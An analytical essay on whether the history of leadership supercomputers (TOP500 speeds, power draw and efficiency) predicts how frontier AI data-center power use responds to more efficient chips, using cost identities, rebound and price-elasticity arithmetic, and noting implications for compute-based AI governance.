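# Why the government supercomputer record may mispredict how frontier AI responds to new hardware

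## What does the government record show, and what is it used to predict?

A leadership supercomputer is a machine at or near the top of the world ranking for speed. Usually a government pays for it and scientists or weapons designers run it. El Capitan, the fastest American machine, helps the US government develop and maintain its nuclear stockpile, as The Express Tribune (2026) reports. Leadership supercomputers now perform tens of millions of times as much arithmetic per watt as they did in the mid-1970s, yet the largest draw hundreds of times as much power as the largest did then.

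That supercomputer history suggests that the data centers where companies train and run AI models won't get smaller, even if chips get much better. Whether it can support this prediction depends first on what the record contains.

### How the ranking works

The record since 1993 comes mostly from the TOP500, a list of the 500 fastest known systems that appears every June and November. It started as a one-off exercise for a small conference in Mannheim and continued because comparing the first two editions was so informative (TOP500, 2026). Speed here means FLOP/s, the number of operations on decimal-type numbers that a machine completes per second. A gigaflop is a billion FLOP/s, a petaflop is a million billion, and an exaflop is a billion billion.

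Operators measure that speed with Linpack, a test in which the computer solves a dense system of n linear equations in n unknowns. The solution takes roughly (2/3)n³ operations, and the score is that number divided by the running time. LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, China, that took first place in June 2026, solved a system with about 37.6 million unknowns (Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2026), which takes about 3.6 × 10²² operations. At LineShine's 2.198 exaflops, the run would last about four and a half hours and draw 42 megawatts.

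Linpack requires 64-bit precision, or about sixteen decimal digits per number. Much of science needs that precision, but AI can often use 16, 8 or 4 bits. Chips can do far more of these shorter operations per second and per watt, so a machine's rank on the TOP500 list is a poor guide to how useful it is for AI. TOP500 reports that on a variant of the test that permits mixed precision, El Capitan reaches 16.7 exaflops, while LineShine, which has no special circuits for short numbers, reaches only 7.92.

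The list also has gaps. Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Green HPC* that participation is voluntary, that operators report their own results with almost no independent checks, and that some large companies have no interest in taking part. Microsoft did submit its Eagle system, now ranked seventh, but the entry has no power figure. The TOP500 is a poor census of the world's computing, though a much better one of publicly funded machines.

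### Fifty years of speed and power

The table below lists eight machines that were each the world's fastest in their day. The last four rows use the June 2026 entries from Meuer and colleagues, which include upgrades made after a machine first took the lead. These entries are still current because the top ten did not change in the November list (TOP500, 2026). The speeds for 1993, 2013 and 2018 come from TOP500's own history of its number-one systems.

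Power is harder to determine. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gives the power Tianhe-2 and Summit required at their peak, not what they drew during the test. The Cray-1 was the world's fastest computer from 1976 to 1982, before the list began, according to the Computer History Museum's *The Cray-1 Supercomputer*. Its speed here is a theoretical maximum, based on two operations per tick of an 80-megahertz clock. *CRI Cray-1A S/N 3*, a page by NCAR, the American atmospheric research center that ran one, gives its power as 115 kilowatts, but that covers only the computer. Storage and cooling brought the total to 250 kilowatts, according to The Register (2008).

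| Machine | First led in | Speed | Power (MW) | Gigaflops per watt | Kind of power figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cray-1 | 1976 | 160 megaflops (theoretical) | 0.115 | 0.0000014 | specification |
| CM-5 | 1993 | 59.7 gigaflops | – | – | none reported |
| Tianhe-2 | 2013 | 33.9 petaflops | 24 | 1.4 | peak requirement |
| Summit | 2018 | 122 petaflops | 13 | 9.4 | peak requirement |
| Fugaku | 2020 | 442 petaflops | 29.9 | 14.8 | measured, operator's report |
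| Frontier | 2022 | 1.353 exaflops | 24.6 | 55.0 | measured, operator's report |
| El Capitan | 2024 | 1.809 exaflops | 29.7 | 60.9 | measured, operator's report |
| LineShine | 2026 | 2.198 exaflops | 42.2 | 52.1 | measured, operator's report |

Between June 1993 and June 2026, the fastest machine's Linpack score rose by a factor of about 37 million, equivalent to multiplying by 1.7 each year.

Pilz and colleagues cite a much lower growth rate for the top machine, 1.45 times a year between 1994 and 2023, which they converted from a doubling time of 1.87 years reported by Benhari and colleagues. This can't be right as a long-run rate, because a series that began at 59.7 gigaflops in 1993 and grew 1.45 times a year would still be below 13 petaflops in 2026, and the American machine Sequoia passed that mark in 2012.

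The gap probably comes from averaging. Benhari and colleagues describe their 1.87 years as an average doubling time, and an average of doubling times gives slow periods too much weight. For example, in *Our analysis of supercomputer efficiency over time*, the energy researcher Koomey found that the top speed doubled about every year from 2002 to 2009 and then every 2.3 years until 2019. That makes a little over eleven doublings in seventeen years, or one every 1.5 years. Averaging the two doubling times, weighted by the number of years each lasted, gives nearly 1.8 years instead.

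The slowdown is real. The list's entries imply growth of 1.94 times a year from the CM-5 to Tianhe-2, and 1.38 times a year from Tianhe-2 to LineShine. So 1.45 describes the last decade or so fairly well, but not the whole record. The main contrast Pilz and colleagues draw, with AI clusters whose speed grew 2.5 times a year, therefore still holds after the correction.

The only long comparison of power use is between the Cray-1 and LineShine. Power use rose 367-fold in fifty years, or about 12 percent a year. The rate is nearer 11 percent if the Cray-1's power use includes storage and cooling. Power data from the middle of this period are mostly missing. The power column is empty for the leading machines on the June 1994 list (TOP500, 1994) and in TOP500's *CM-5/1024* entry, and Koomey considers the efficiency data reliable only from about 2009.

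Where the data are good, power draw has risen less steadily than the fifty-year rate suggests. Power is speed divided by efficiency, so it rises only when speed grows faster than efficiency. Koomey's doubling times for the top machine from 2009 to 2019 are 2.3 years for speed and 2.1 years for efficiency, which implies that its power draw fell by roughly 3 percent a year. Summit required about half the power of Tianhe-2, and Frontier draws 5 megawatts less than Fugaku while being three times as fast. El Capitan draws almost exactly as much as Fugaku, so among the number-one machines only LineShine, in 2026, clearly exceeded the 2020 level.

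In any case, LineShine is weak evidence that better chips lead to bigger machines, because it does less work per watt than El Capitan, its predecessor. At El Capitan's efficiency, it would have needed 36 megawatts to reach the same speed, not 42, so about half of the increase in power comes from less efficient hardware.

Lower down the list, some buyers used part of the efficiency gain to cut their electricity bills. Germany's JUPITER, installed in 2025, is as fast as Aurora, an American system from 2023, but draws 15.8 megawatts to Aurora's 38.7. The size of the gain also depends on the benchmark. On HPCG, which is closer to the data-heavy work of real applications, El Capitan scores 17.4 petaflops and Fugaku, which is four years older, scores 16.0 with nearly the same power.

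### What changed inside the machines

The record is appealing as a guide partly because it spans several changes of hardware. The Cray-1 used bipolar transistors, which are fast but run hot. During the 1990s, builders moved to CMOS, the transistor technology of nearly all processors today, which uses most of its energy when it switches. Around the same time, they replaced many of their custom processors with chips that also served a larger market. The CM-5 ran on 1,024 SuperSPARC processors, which Sun also sold in workstations. Roadrunner, which in 2008 became the first machine to pass a petaflop, used a variant of the processor in the Sony PlayStation 3.

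The third change was the move from general-purpose processors (CPUs) to accelerators, mostly graphics chips (GPUs), which do a narrow class of work very efficiently. *Energy Efficiency trends in HPC* (Suarez, Amaya and colleagues, 2025) attributes the move to the end of Dennard scaling, in which smaller transistors allowed ever faster clocks. Leakage currents and heat ended it around 2004, and more speed then had to come from more processor cores in parallel, and later from specialization. GPUs run at lower clock rates than CPUs and use less energy per operation. Titan, which led the list in November 2012, had one GPU in each of its 18,688 nodes.

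The shift to accelerators is not complete. Benhari and colleagues found that machines without accelerators were about a tenth as efficient as machines with them, but two years later LineShine, which uses only CPUs, came within 15 percent of El Capitan.

Every change since the 1990s has taken place within CMOS, so the TOP500 contains no example of how buyers respond to a different kind of device. One candidate is superconducting logic, which no leadership machine has used. It computes with Josephson junctions instead of transistors and is the subject of *Unconventional compute methods and future challenges for superconducting digital computing* (2025).

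An older break was the replacement of vacuum tubes by transistors. Excluding air conditioning, ENIAC, the American tube computer of 1946, needed about 174 kilowatts, IBM's NORC, from 1955, about 168, and the Cray-1, from 1976, 115. The Cray-1 thus drew a third less power than ENIAC, the leading machine thirty years earlier, and did vastly more work. The evidence is thin because it rests on three machines, with a gap of two decades before the Cray-1, which also used integrated circuits, a second innovation that complicates the comparison. Still, this is the only change of basic device for which there are figures, and it doesn't fit the idea that the power drawn by leading machines always goes up.

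### The inference to AI

The argument from supercomputers to AI goes roughly like this:

1. Since the 1970s, hardware for leadership supercomputers has become enormously more efficient.
2. Over the same decades the power draw of the leading machines rose.
3. It rose because buyers put the savings into larger machines: they had budgets to spend and always had more work for a faster computer.
4. The companies that build frontier AI are like those buyers in the respects that matter.
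5. So more efficient chips will not shrink the physical footprint of frontier AI, meaning its buildings, electricity, cooling and chips.

This argument is a reconstruction and shouldn't be attributed to any particular author, though several come close to it. Most of them start from coal. In 1865 the British economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased England's coal consumption. Economists call the share of a saving lost to extra use the rebound. When the rebound exceeds 100 percent, total use rises, which they call backfire or the Jevons paradox. Axios' *Nvidia's race to outpace physics* (2026) applies the coal story to AI chips, on the view that electricity is physically limited while demand for AI "appears unlimited". *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) goes further and predicts that even a tenfold gain in hardware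 efficiency would probably go into deeper reasoning and larger deployments. It also describes an earlier setting in which efficiency did lower costs and emissions because demand for computation was finite.

Suarez and colleagues write that savings on a single supercomputer run often disappear because users run the program more often or centers install larger systems for the same money. They say only strict limits from funders or governments could prevent this. Their claim is premise 3, and they work in the field, but they do not forecast what will happen in commercial AI. *Sustainable Computing* (2022) covers all of computing and finds that past efficiency gains have not reduced its energy use because demand grew faster. That is a somewhat different mechanism from a budget that someone always spends.

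The argument depends mainly on premise 4, and most differences between a national laboratory and an AI company are relevant to whether that premise holds. Premises 2 and 3 also have weaknesses, as the power figures above suggest.

The answer also matters to governments that want to oversee AI, because they have few physical means of doing so. Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that computing power is a particularly effective means of oversight compared with data and algorithms, in part because outsiders can detect and measure it. A very large site needs a grid connection and a cooling plant, both of which are hard to hide. Pilz and colleagues estimate that Colossus, a cluster run by the AI company xAI, required about 300 megawatts in March 2025, as much as 250,000 American households; the research group Epoch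 AI estimates 280. Inspectors can keep finding and counting such sites if better chips only make them bigger, but a search for large sites would miss a company that used some new kind of hardware to do the same work in an ordinary office building.

Even a sound version of the inference is only limited reassurance, because it applies to the frontier, not to a fixed level of computing. Switzerland's Alps, installed in 2024, nearly matches the Linpack speed of Fugaku, installed in 2020, on less than a quarter of the power. A capability that needs a conspicuous site today may need a much less conspicuous one in a few years, regardless of how the largest machines change.

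"Supercomputers got more efficient and still used more power" also bundles together several claims, and they could fare very differently in AI.

One claim, about direction, is that the power draw of the leading machines does not fall when hardware improves. This is true over fifty years, but more than once the new leading machine has drawn less power than the one it replaced. Anyone who applies the claim to AI therefore has to say whether they mean the next generation of chips or the next several decades.

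In the government record, power rose by about 12 percent a year while speed rose by about 60 percent, so efficiency gains accounted for most of the growth in speed. AI has not followed this pattern so far. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the power needs of the leading AI clusters doubled every year from 2019 to 2025.

The claim about a ceiling is that leadership machines stay within tens of megawatts. Every number-one system in the table since 2013 has drawn between 13 and 42 megawatts. Benhari and colleagues recall a 2011 projection that an exaflop machine might need up to 100 megawatts, but Frontier reached an exaflop with about 23, not far above the 20-megawatt target of American planners. Colossus, at seven times the draw of LineShine, had already exceeded any such ceiling by early 2025. Taken literally, this part of the pattern doesn't carry over to frontier AI, and what limited the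 government machines' power use remains an open question.

The claim about cause is that buyers spend their full budgets, and that this determines how much electricity their machines use. The TOP500 doesn't list prices, so it can't show whether this is true. Pilz and colleagues observe that the budgets of the government projects behind the list grew only slowly, which would fit the claim. But a laboratory that always spent a fixed sum and one that always used a fixed electricity supply could have produced much the same record of speeds and megawatts. If a new chip cost twice as much per watt as earlier chips, the first laboratory would use half as much power, while the second would spend twice as much to use the same amount.

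## When does better hardware raise power draw, and when does it lower it?

The two laboratories react differently because one holds its spending fixed and the other its electricity. Two equations show what follows in each case. Both are identities, which means they are true by definition for any machine:

power = computing speed ÷ energy efficiency

power = hardware budget ÷ hardware cost per watt

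A machine's power draw equals its speed divided by its efficiency, so power in the supercomputer record rose only when speed grew faster than efficiency. Power draw also equals the amount spent on hardware divided by the hardware's price per watt. If a laboratory spent $600 million on hardware costing $15 per watt, its machine would draw 40 megawatts.

Energy efficiency appears only in the first equation. A buyer who needs a fixed speed will use less power with each more efficient chip. With a fixed budget, power draw falls only if hardware costs more per watt, and a more efficient chip can raise or lower that price.

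Which way it moves depends on performance per dollar. Dividing speed per watt by speed per dollar leaves dollars per watt, so:

hardware cost per watt = energy efficiency ÷ performance per dollar

The same efficiency gain can lower power draw, raise it or leave it unchanged, depending on how much speed per dollar improves. Suppose the laboratory with $600 million can buy a chip twice as efficient as its old one. If the new chip offers the same speed per dollar, the cost of hardware rises from $15 to $30 per watt and the machine's draw falls from 40 to 20 megawatts. If it offers twice the speed per dollar, the cost per watt and the draw stay the same. If it offers four times the speed per dollar, the cost falls to $7.50 per watt and the draw rises to 80 megawatts.

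So even if buyers spend their savings on larger machines (premise 3), power draw rises only if hardware also gets cheaper per watt or budgets grow.

### Rebound, backfire and price elasticity

Most arguments about efficiency and energy use don't start from a fixed budget. They start from the rebound. If the expected saving is the one that would occur with no change in behavior, then:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

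*The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) describes a simulation in which every sector of an economy becomes 5 percent more energy-efficient. Energy use falls by 3.5 percent at first but by only 2.5 percent in the long run, so the rebound, or the share of the expected saving that is lost, grows from 30 percent to 50 percent. A rebound above 100 percent is called backfire and means that energy use rises. The paper distinguishes direct rebound, where people use more of the service that became cheaper, from indirect rebound, where the saving changes their demand for other things. Whether better hardware raises an AI cluster's power draw is mostly a question of direct rebound.

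The size of a direct rebound depends on how strongly buyers respond to price. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. For price p and quantity Q:

elasticity = −(p ÷ Q) × (dQ ÷ dp)

Demand is elastic when this number is above one and inelastic when it is below one. Hull and Sattath (2026) apply the idea to a computing market in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*. Bitcoin miners use electricity on calculations that have no value outside mining, and some researchers have proposed replacing these with useful calculations, such as the matrix multiplications AI relies on. The mining reward would then act as a subsidy for useful computing and lower its price. Hull and Sattath show that if the reward is small compared with the market, the switch raises total electricity use when demand is elastic and lowers it when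 demand is inelastic. In their worked example, the elasticity is 3, the reward equals a quarter of what users originally spent on useful computing, and switching to useful calculations raises electricity use by 20 percent.

A fixed budget gives an elasticity of exactly one. If a laboratory always spends B, it buys Q = B ÷ p units of computing, so it buys twice as much when the price halves. The slope dQ ÷ dp is −B ÷ p², which makes the elasticity B ÷ (p × Q). This equals one because p × Q is the budget.

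*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* gives two conditions for a direct rebound, better efficiency and elastic demand, and argues that demand from reasoning models is virtually unbounded because more computing keeps improving their answers. The second condition is too strict, since even inelastic demand produces some rebound and only backfire needs an elasticity above one. More importantly, unbounded demand in this sense doesn't guarantee backfire. A laboratory with a fixed budget has an elasticity of one, even if it could always use more computing. Elasticity exceeds one only if buyers spend more in total when computing gets cheaper.

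### A chip ten times as efficient

Suppose new hardware does ten times as much computing per watt, the cost of each operation also falls tenfold, and the hardware's makers and operators pass all of their savings on to users. If the elasticity is a constant ε, users buy 10^ε times as many operations. Each operation uses a tenth of the electricity, so power draw changes by a factor of 10^ε ÷ 10, or 10^(ε − 1).

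The second and third columns below show the result. The last column covers a different chip, which uses a tenth of the electricity but costs as much to buy, per unit of speed, as the old one. That column assumes electricity made up a tenth of the old cost of computing.

| Price elasticity | New power ÷ old power, if cost also falls tenfold | Rebound in that case | New power ÷ old power, if only electricity use falls |
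|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 59% | 0.11 |
| 1.0 (fixed budget) | 1.00 | 100% | 0.11 |
| 1.1 | 1.26 | 129% | 0.11 |
| 1.5 | 3.16 | 340% | 0.12 |

When cost falls tenfold, small differences in the elasticity of demand have a large effect on power draw. Power draw falls 37 percent if elasticity is 0.8, but triples if it is 1.5. The next section covers how elastic the demand for AI is.

The predicted tripling of power also depends heavily on the assumption that elasticity stays constant. Hull and Sattath use a straight-line demand curve, on which elasticity shrinks as the price falls. If elasticity starts at 1.5 on such a line, a tenfold price cut raises the quantity bought only 2.35 times, and power falls by 76 percent. An elasticity measured from small price changes is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a tenfold cut, unless there is some reason to think new uses will keep appearing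 as the price falls.

With the second chip, elasticity hardly matters. Nine-tenths of the old cost per operation remains, and the other tenth falls to a hundredth of the old cost, so an operation costs 9 percent less. Even at an elasticity of 1.5, users buy only 15 percent more computing, and power draw falls by about 89 percent. Power draw would rise only if the elasticity exceeded 24.

The difference between the two chips lies in the purchase price. Hull and Sattath get their threshold of one by assuming at first that electricity is the only cost, so a chip that saves electricity saves money at the same rate. In AI, electricity is far from the only cost.

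### How much of the cost of AI is electricity?

A tenth is probably a slight overestimate of electricity's share of the cost. Epoch AI models the yearly cost of a typical American data center with one gigawatt of computing equipment, all of it Nvidia's GB200 servers. The total is $8.5 billion, including a yearly share of the purchase price of servers and buildings. Epoch assumes that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, that the equipment runs at 71 percent of its power capacity on average, and that cooling and other overheads add another 14 percent to power use. The site would therefore use 7.1 terawatt-hours a year, which would cost about $590 million, or 7 percent of the total.

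Electricity's share of the yearly cost depends on how long the servers last. If they wear out or become obsolete in three years, the yearly cost rises to about $13 billion and electricity's share drops below 5 percent. If they last seven years, the cost is $7 billion and the share is a little over 8 percent. Costs could also be quite different at a site that runs its own gas turbines, because the model covers only power from the grid.

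Some writers assume that electricity is a much larger share of the cost. Crooked Timber's *AI Electricity use* (2026) assumes that it makes up 25 percent of an $8 billion cost and, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, infers that producing the output took 20 terawatt-hours. Using Epoch AI's share instead would give under 6 terawatt-hours. In Epoch AI's model, electricity would have to cost about 37 cents per kilowatt-hour to reach a quarter of the total cost.

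The 25 percent figure is easier to defend if it includes every cost that scales with power. A chip that needs a tenth of the electricity also needs less cooling, fewer transformers and a smaller building. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate of $11.7 million per megawatt for a data center without its computers, and Epoch AI assigns about 13 percent of facility costs to each year in its model. These figures imply roughly $1.5 million per megawatt a year, or 18 percent of the total, on top of the 7 percent for electricity. If all these costs fell tenfold, computing would become 22 percent cheaper instead of 9 percent. Power draw would still fall by 85 percent at an elasticity of 1.5, and by more at lower elasticities.

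The example overstates the chip's benefit in one respect, because it treats the whole installation as ten times more efficient. According to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), less than half of an AI data center's power goes to the AI chips. Pilz and colleagues assume that processors, switches, storage and other equipment add 103 percent to the power of the AI chips. If only the AI chips became ten times more efficient, power per operation would fall by about 44 percent. People who expect a new kind of chip to make data centers vanish could therefore be disappointed by one that leaves memory, networks and storage unchanged, even if nobody uses it to do more computing.

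Electricity's small share of the cost also changes how the coal analogy applies. In *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025) criticize a forecast by Patterson and colleagues that the carbon footprint of training AI models will level off and then shrink as hardware, software and data centers improve. They consider the opposite highly plausible, because cost savings from more efficient AI hardware can create demand for new uses. But their argument depends on cost savings, and with electricity at 7 percent of the cost, using less of it saves little money. A chip that does the same work for a tenth of the electricity, at the same price, would support Patterson and colleagues' forecast, whereas a far cheaper chip that is only slightly more efficient could raise power use a lot.

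The two kinds of improvement often come together. A manufacturer that fits more computing into the same piece of silicon may improve both speed per watt and speed per dollar. But if a chip saves its buyer a lot of electricity, or lets the buyer do more work at a crowded site, the seller may charge more for it, so less of the saving reaches users.

### When the site's megawatts are fixed

So far, demand or money has limited the size of the system. If the limit is instead the electricity a site can get, power stays the same and, by the first identity, a tenfold gain in efficiency means ten times the computing speed.

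This holds only if the owner wants to fill the site and can afford to. At $23 per watt, about the figure for Colossus, the hardware to fill a one-gigawatt site costs $23 billion. If a new chip delivers ten times the performance per watt and per dollar, the cost per watt doesn't change, and filling the site still costs $23 billion. If performance per watt rises tenfold but performance per dollar stays the same, hardware costs ten times as much per watt, and filling the site costs $230 billion. At that price many owners would leave part of the site empty, and money rather than electricity would limit the size of the system.

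The prediction that better chips won't shrink AI's footprint is therefore most reliable where electricity is scarce and hardware is cheap. A later section covers how often AI companies are in that position.

### What drove the growth of AI clusters?

The identities can also be applied to recent data. Pilz and colleagues collected public information on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. To estimate growth rates, they fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the ten fastest in the world when they came into service. Their measure of speed is the theoretical maximum at 16-bit precision, so it isn't comparable with Linpack scores. Their measure of power is the peak requirement of the whole installation, including cooling.

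| Quantity | Growth per year | 90 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computing speed | 2.5 times | 2.4 to 2.7 |
| Hardware cost, after inflation | 1.9 times | 1.8 to 2.1 |
| Power requirement | 2.0 times | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Energy efficiency | 1.34 times | 1.25 to 1.43 |

By the first identity, power should have grown 2.5 ÷ 1.34 = 1.87 times a year, not 2.0. The difference is mostly rounding. Pilz and colleagues also give a 13-month doubling time for power, which is about 1.9 times a year, close to 1.87.

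Under the second identity, nearly all of the growth in power came from larger budgets. If power grew by a factor of 2.0 a year and budgets by 1.9, the remaining factor of 1.05 means hardware became about 5 percent cheaper per watt each year. If power also grew by a factor of 1.9, the cost per watt didn't change.

Speed per dollar improved by a factor of 1.32 a year (2.5 ÷ 1.9) and speed per watt by a factor of 1.34. Because these rates are nearly equal, a company that spent the same amount on a new cluster every year from 2019 to 2025 would have bought faster clusters with about the same power draw. If it had bought the same speed each year instead, the power draw would have fallen by about 25 percent a year.

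The number of chips in the leading systems grew 1.6 times a year. The rest of the growth in their power and cost came from each chip and its share of the other equipment, for which power and cost each grew about 1.2 times a year. Individual chips therefore did not come to use less power, and the cost per watt changed little because power and cost rose together.

These rates are less certain than the confidence intervals suggest. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and it covers government systems much better than company systems. It includes less than 4 percent of Google's own AI chips and none of Apple's systems. For 85 percent of the systems, Pilz and colleagues estimated power from the number and type of chips. They often estimated cost the same way. When both are estimated this way, the number of chips cancels out of the cost per watt, which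 then depends mostly on the list price and rated power of a few Nvidia products.

Reported costs come mainly from public projects, which often get large discounts, while costs for the later commercial systems are mostly estimated with a standard 15 percent discount. Governments owned many of the largest systems in 2019 and companies owned most of them by 2025, so part of the apparent growth in budgets may come from the loss of these discounts. Pilz and colleagues cite a report that companies have paid 1.5 to 2 times as much for chips as the American national laboratories. Even in the extreme case where every system at the start of the period cost half the commercial price and none at the end did, budgets would have grown 1.7 times a year at constant prices. Lower hardware costs per watt would account for the remaining factor of about 1.2 in the growth of power draw, so budgets would still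 be the larger cause.

### From Summit to Colossus

Comparing individual machines leads to a similar conclusion. Summit had the highest power requirement of the ten fastest AI supercomputers in January 2019, and Colossus had the highest in March 2025. The comparison also includes Frontier, which came between them. The speeds, costs and power figures below come from Pilz and colleagues, and the ratios are calculated from them.

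| | Summit | Frontier | Colossus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at 16 bits (exaflops) | 3.46 | 14.4 | 198 |
| Hardware cost (2025 dollars) | $200 million | $600 million | $7 billion |
| Peak power requirement (MW) | 13 | 40 | 300 |
| Hardware cost per watt | $15 | $15 | $23 |
| Gigaflops per watt | 266 | 360 | 660 |
| Gigaflops per dollar | 17 | 24 | 28 |

Colossus cost 35 times as much as Summit and is 57 times as fast. It does 2.5 times as much computing per watt, so it needs 23 times the power. If xAI had spent only Summit's $200 million, at Colossus's $23 per watt, its machine would have needed less than 9 megawatts, a third less than Summit, and still been 1.6 times as fast. On these figures, better hardware lowered the power draw per dollar, but a much larger budget raised the total.

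The rise in cost per watt from $15 to $23 is uncertain, though. Colossus's cost is an estimate that could easily be wrong by a factor of three, so its cost per watt could be anywhere from about $8 to $70. Summit's price also reflects a discount of close to 50 percent on its GPUs, according to a report that Pilz and colleagues cite, and that discount alone might explain the difference. The larger budget is much more certain. Even at a third of the estimate, Colossus would have cost more than eleven times as much as Summit.

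Frontier complicates the usual account of government machines, because it needed about three times as much power as Summit and also cost about three times as much, so the cost per watt was the same. Frontier's 40 megawatts is a peak estimate, scaled up from the power it drew during the Linpack test, so it is higher than the measured figure given earlier. Still, power rose between these two machines because the government spent more money, not because a fixed budget used up every efficiency gain.

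The pace has picked up since early 2025. Epoch AI finds that the record for power capacity at a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. Power capacity therefore grew 2.3 times a year and computing capacity 3.3 times, which implies that computing per watt at the record sites improved about 1.4 times a year. Efficiency improved slightly faster than before, and power also grew faster.

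Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest site, built by Amazon for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. Pilz and colleagues extended their trend and got 600 megawatts for the largest system in June 2026, but xAI's Colossus 2 had a capacity of about 946 megawatts by then. The figures don't measure quite the same thing, because Epoch AI counts all the computing equipment on a campus and leaves out cooling. Including cooling would widen the gap.

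The efficiency gain at these sites is also uneven. New Carlisle took the record by being bigger. In March 2026 it had about 3.5 times the computing capacity that Colossus had in February 2025, and it used 3.3 times the power. That makes the two sites about equally efficient, within the error of Epoch AI's power estimates, which are often off by tens of percent.

None of this gives the elasticity of demand for AI computing, which describes how buyers respond to price when nothing else changes. From 2019 to 2025 the hardware cost of a unit of speed fell by a factor of 1.32 a year, and the speed of the leading clusters rose 2.5 times a year. If the lower price had caused all of that growth, the elasticity would be 3.3, and a tenfold chip that was also ten times cheaper would raise power use about 200-fold. But AI companies would have wanted far larger clusters in 2025 than in 2019 even if chips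 had not improved. ChatGPT had 50 million weekly users in 2023 and roughly a billion by June 2026, as Ostrovsky reports.

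## Does demand for AI grow enough to absorb efficiency gains?

Scientists ask for far more supercomputer time than governments provide, and AI companies have more customers than their chips can easily serve. Either group could fill a faster machine immediately. But scientists don't pay for supercomputer time, so their unmet requests bring in no money for a larger machine. An AI company can use the money from its customers to buy more chips.

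### Free time on government machines

The US Department of Energy gives researchers time on Frontier and Aurora mainly through competitions. The largest, INCITE, distributes up to 60 percent of the available time. Researchers in any country can apply, panels of outside experts judge the proposals, and a committee makes the awards (INCITE, 2025). Applicants have to show that they couldn't run their computation anywhere else.

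The program counts time in node-hours, each of which is one node of a machine used for one hour. *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar* (Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar, 2026) gives the totals for 2026, which also include Polaris, a smaller machine at Argonne National Laboratory.

| Machine | Requested (million node-hours) | Awarded (million node-hours) | Requested ÷ awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 82 | 37 | 2.2 |
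| Aurora | 53 | 29.3 | 1.8 |
| Polaris | 6.9 | 2.45 | 2.8 |

Frontier has 9,856 nodes, so it could deliver at most 86 million node-hours in a year. Requests to the INCITE program alone would have nearly filled the machine. Reviewers judged 88 percent of the proposals meritorious, but INCITE accepted only 46 percent of the new ones.

Rejected applicants can wait a year, use a smaller computer or drop the project, but their demand doesn't add nodes to Frontier. An average award is worth several million dollars, according to Berrill and colleagues, and the winners pay nothing unless they want to keep their results proprietary. A long queue may help the department argue for a larger successor, but that takes years and someone else must agree to fund it.

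Demand has also continued to exceed supply after a large increase in supply. Berkeley Lab reported that applicants for 2020 requested more than three times what INCITE planned to award. Oak Ridge's main machine has since changed from Summit to Frontier, which is roughly ten times as fast, yet requests are still twice the awards. Scientists evidently found uses for several times as much computing within six years. Some applicants may request more than they need, since they pay nothing and may receive less than they ask for. But even if all of the demand is real, it didn't determine how much electricity Frontier uses.

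### When users pay

AI companies charge software developers by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Each additional customer brings revenue that the company can use to rent or buy chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

When an AI company cuts its prices, customers spend more in total only if their price elasticity of demand is above one, so even a large rise in use may not bring the company any extra money for chips.

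Like Frontier, AI companies currently have more demand than they can meet. Sevilla (2026) estimated in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Some of this demand comes from people willing to pay, unlike the queue for Frontier, so companies have a reason to build more capacity.

### From a better chip to a larger power bill

A more efficient chip can raise power use through demand only if all five steps in a sequence happen. The chip must lower the cost of a token, the AI company must lower its price, customers must buy more tokens, those tokens must need more computing, and that computing must need more power than the chip saved.

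The first link is weak if the chip saves only electricity, which is about 7 percent of the cost of running an AI data center. But if a company improves its software to produce each token with half as many operations, it needs half the chip time as well as half the electricity, so the whole cost falls.

Price doesn't have to follow cost. On July 30, 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of three related models, by 80 percent and that of Terra, the middle one, by 20 percent. It left the price of Sol, the most capable, unchanged. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) credits improvements to the company's models and software. It quantifies two of them, a 20 percent reduction in the cost of serving and a gain of more than 15 percent in token-generation efficiency. Together these would lower costs by about 30 percent, much less than Luna's 80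 percent price cut. OpenAI may have made other savings that it didn't quantify, but it also had a commercial reason to cut prices. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that customers had become more interested in price and that cheaper Chinese models were putting pressure on American companies.

Prices can rise while the technology improves. Google scheduled the prices of two Gemini 4 models to double on December 1, 2026, according to the programmer Willison's comparison of list prices. In the same comparison, though, GPT-6 Luna costs 50 cents per million output tokens, a twelfth of the $6 that Willison (2026) recorded for GPT-5.6 Luna in June.

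Power use depends heavily on how much of a saving the company passes on to customers. Suppose a new chip halves both the cost and the electricity needed for a token, and the elasticity of demand is 1.1. If the company passes on the full saving, customers buy 2.14 times as many tokens and power use rises by 7 percent. If it passes on only half, the price falls by 25 percent, customers buy 1.37 times as many tokens, and power use falls by 31 percent. Power use would then rise only if the elasticity exceeded 2.4. But the company might spend its extra profit on chips for training new models, so a high price doesn't guarantee lower power use.

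Tokens are also a poor measure of computing. AI agents carry out long tasks in many steps and repeatedly send a model the same instructions and files, so servers can store the results of processing them. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes agent traffic in which servers could reuse stored results more than 95 percent of the time. These repeated tokens need much less computing than new ones, and OpenAI charges 90 percent less for them. A company could therefore report a huge rise in tokens without a matching rise in computing.

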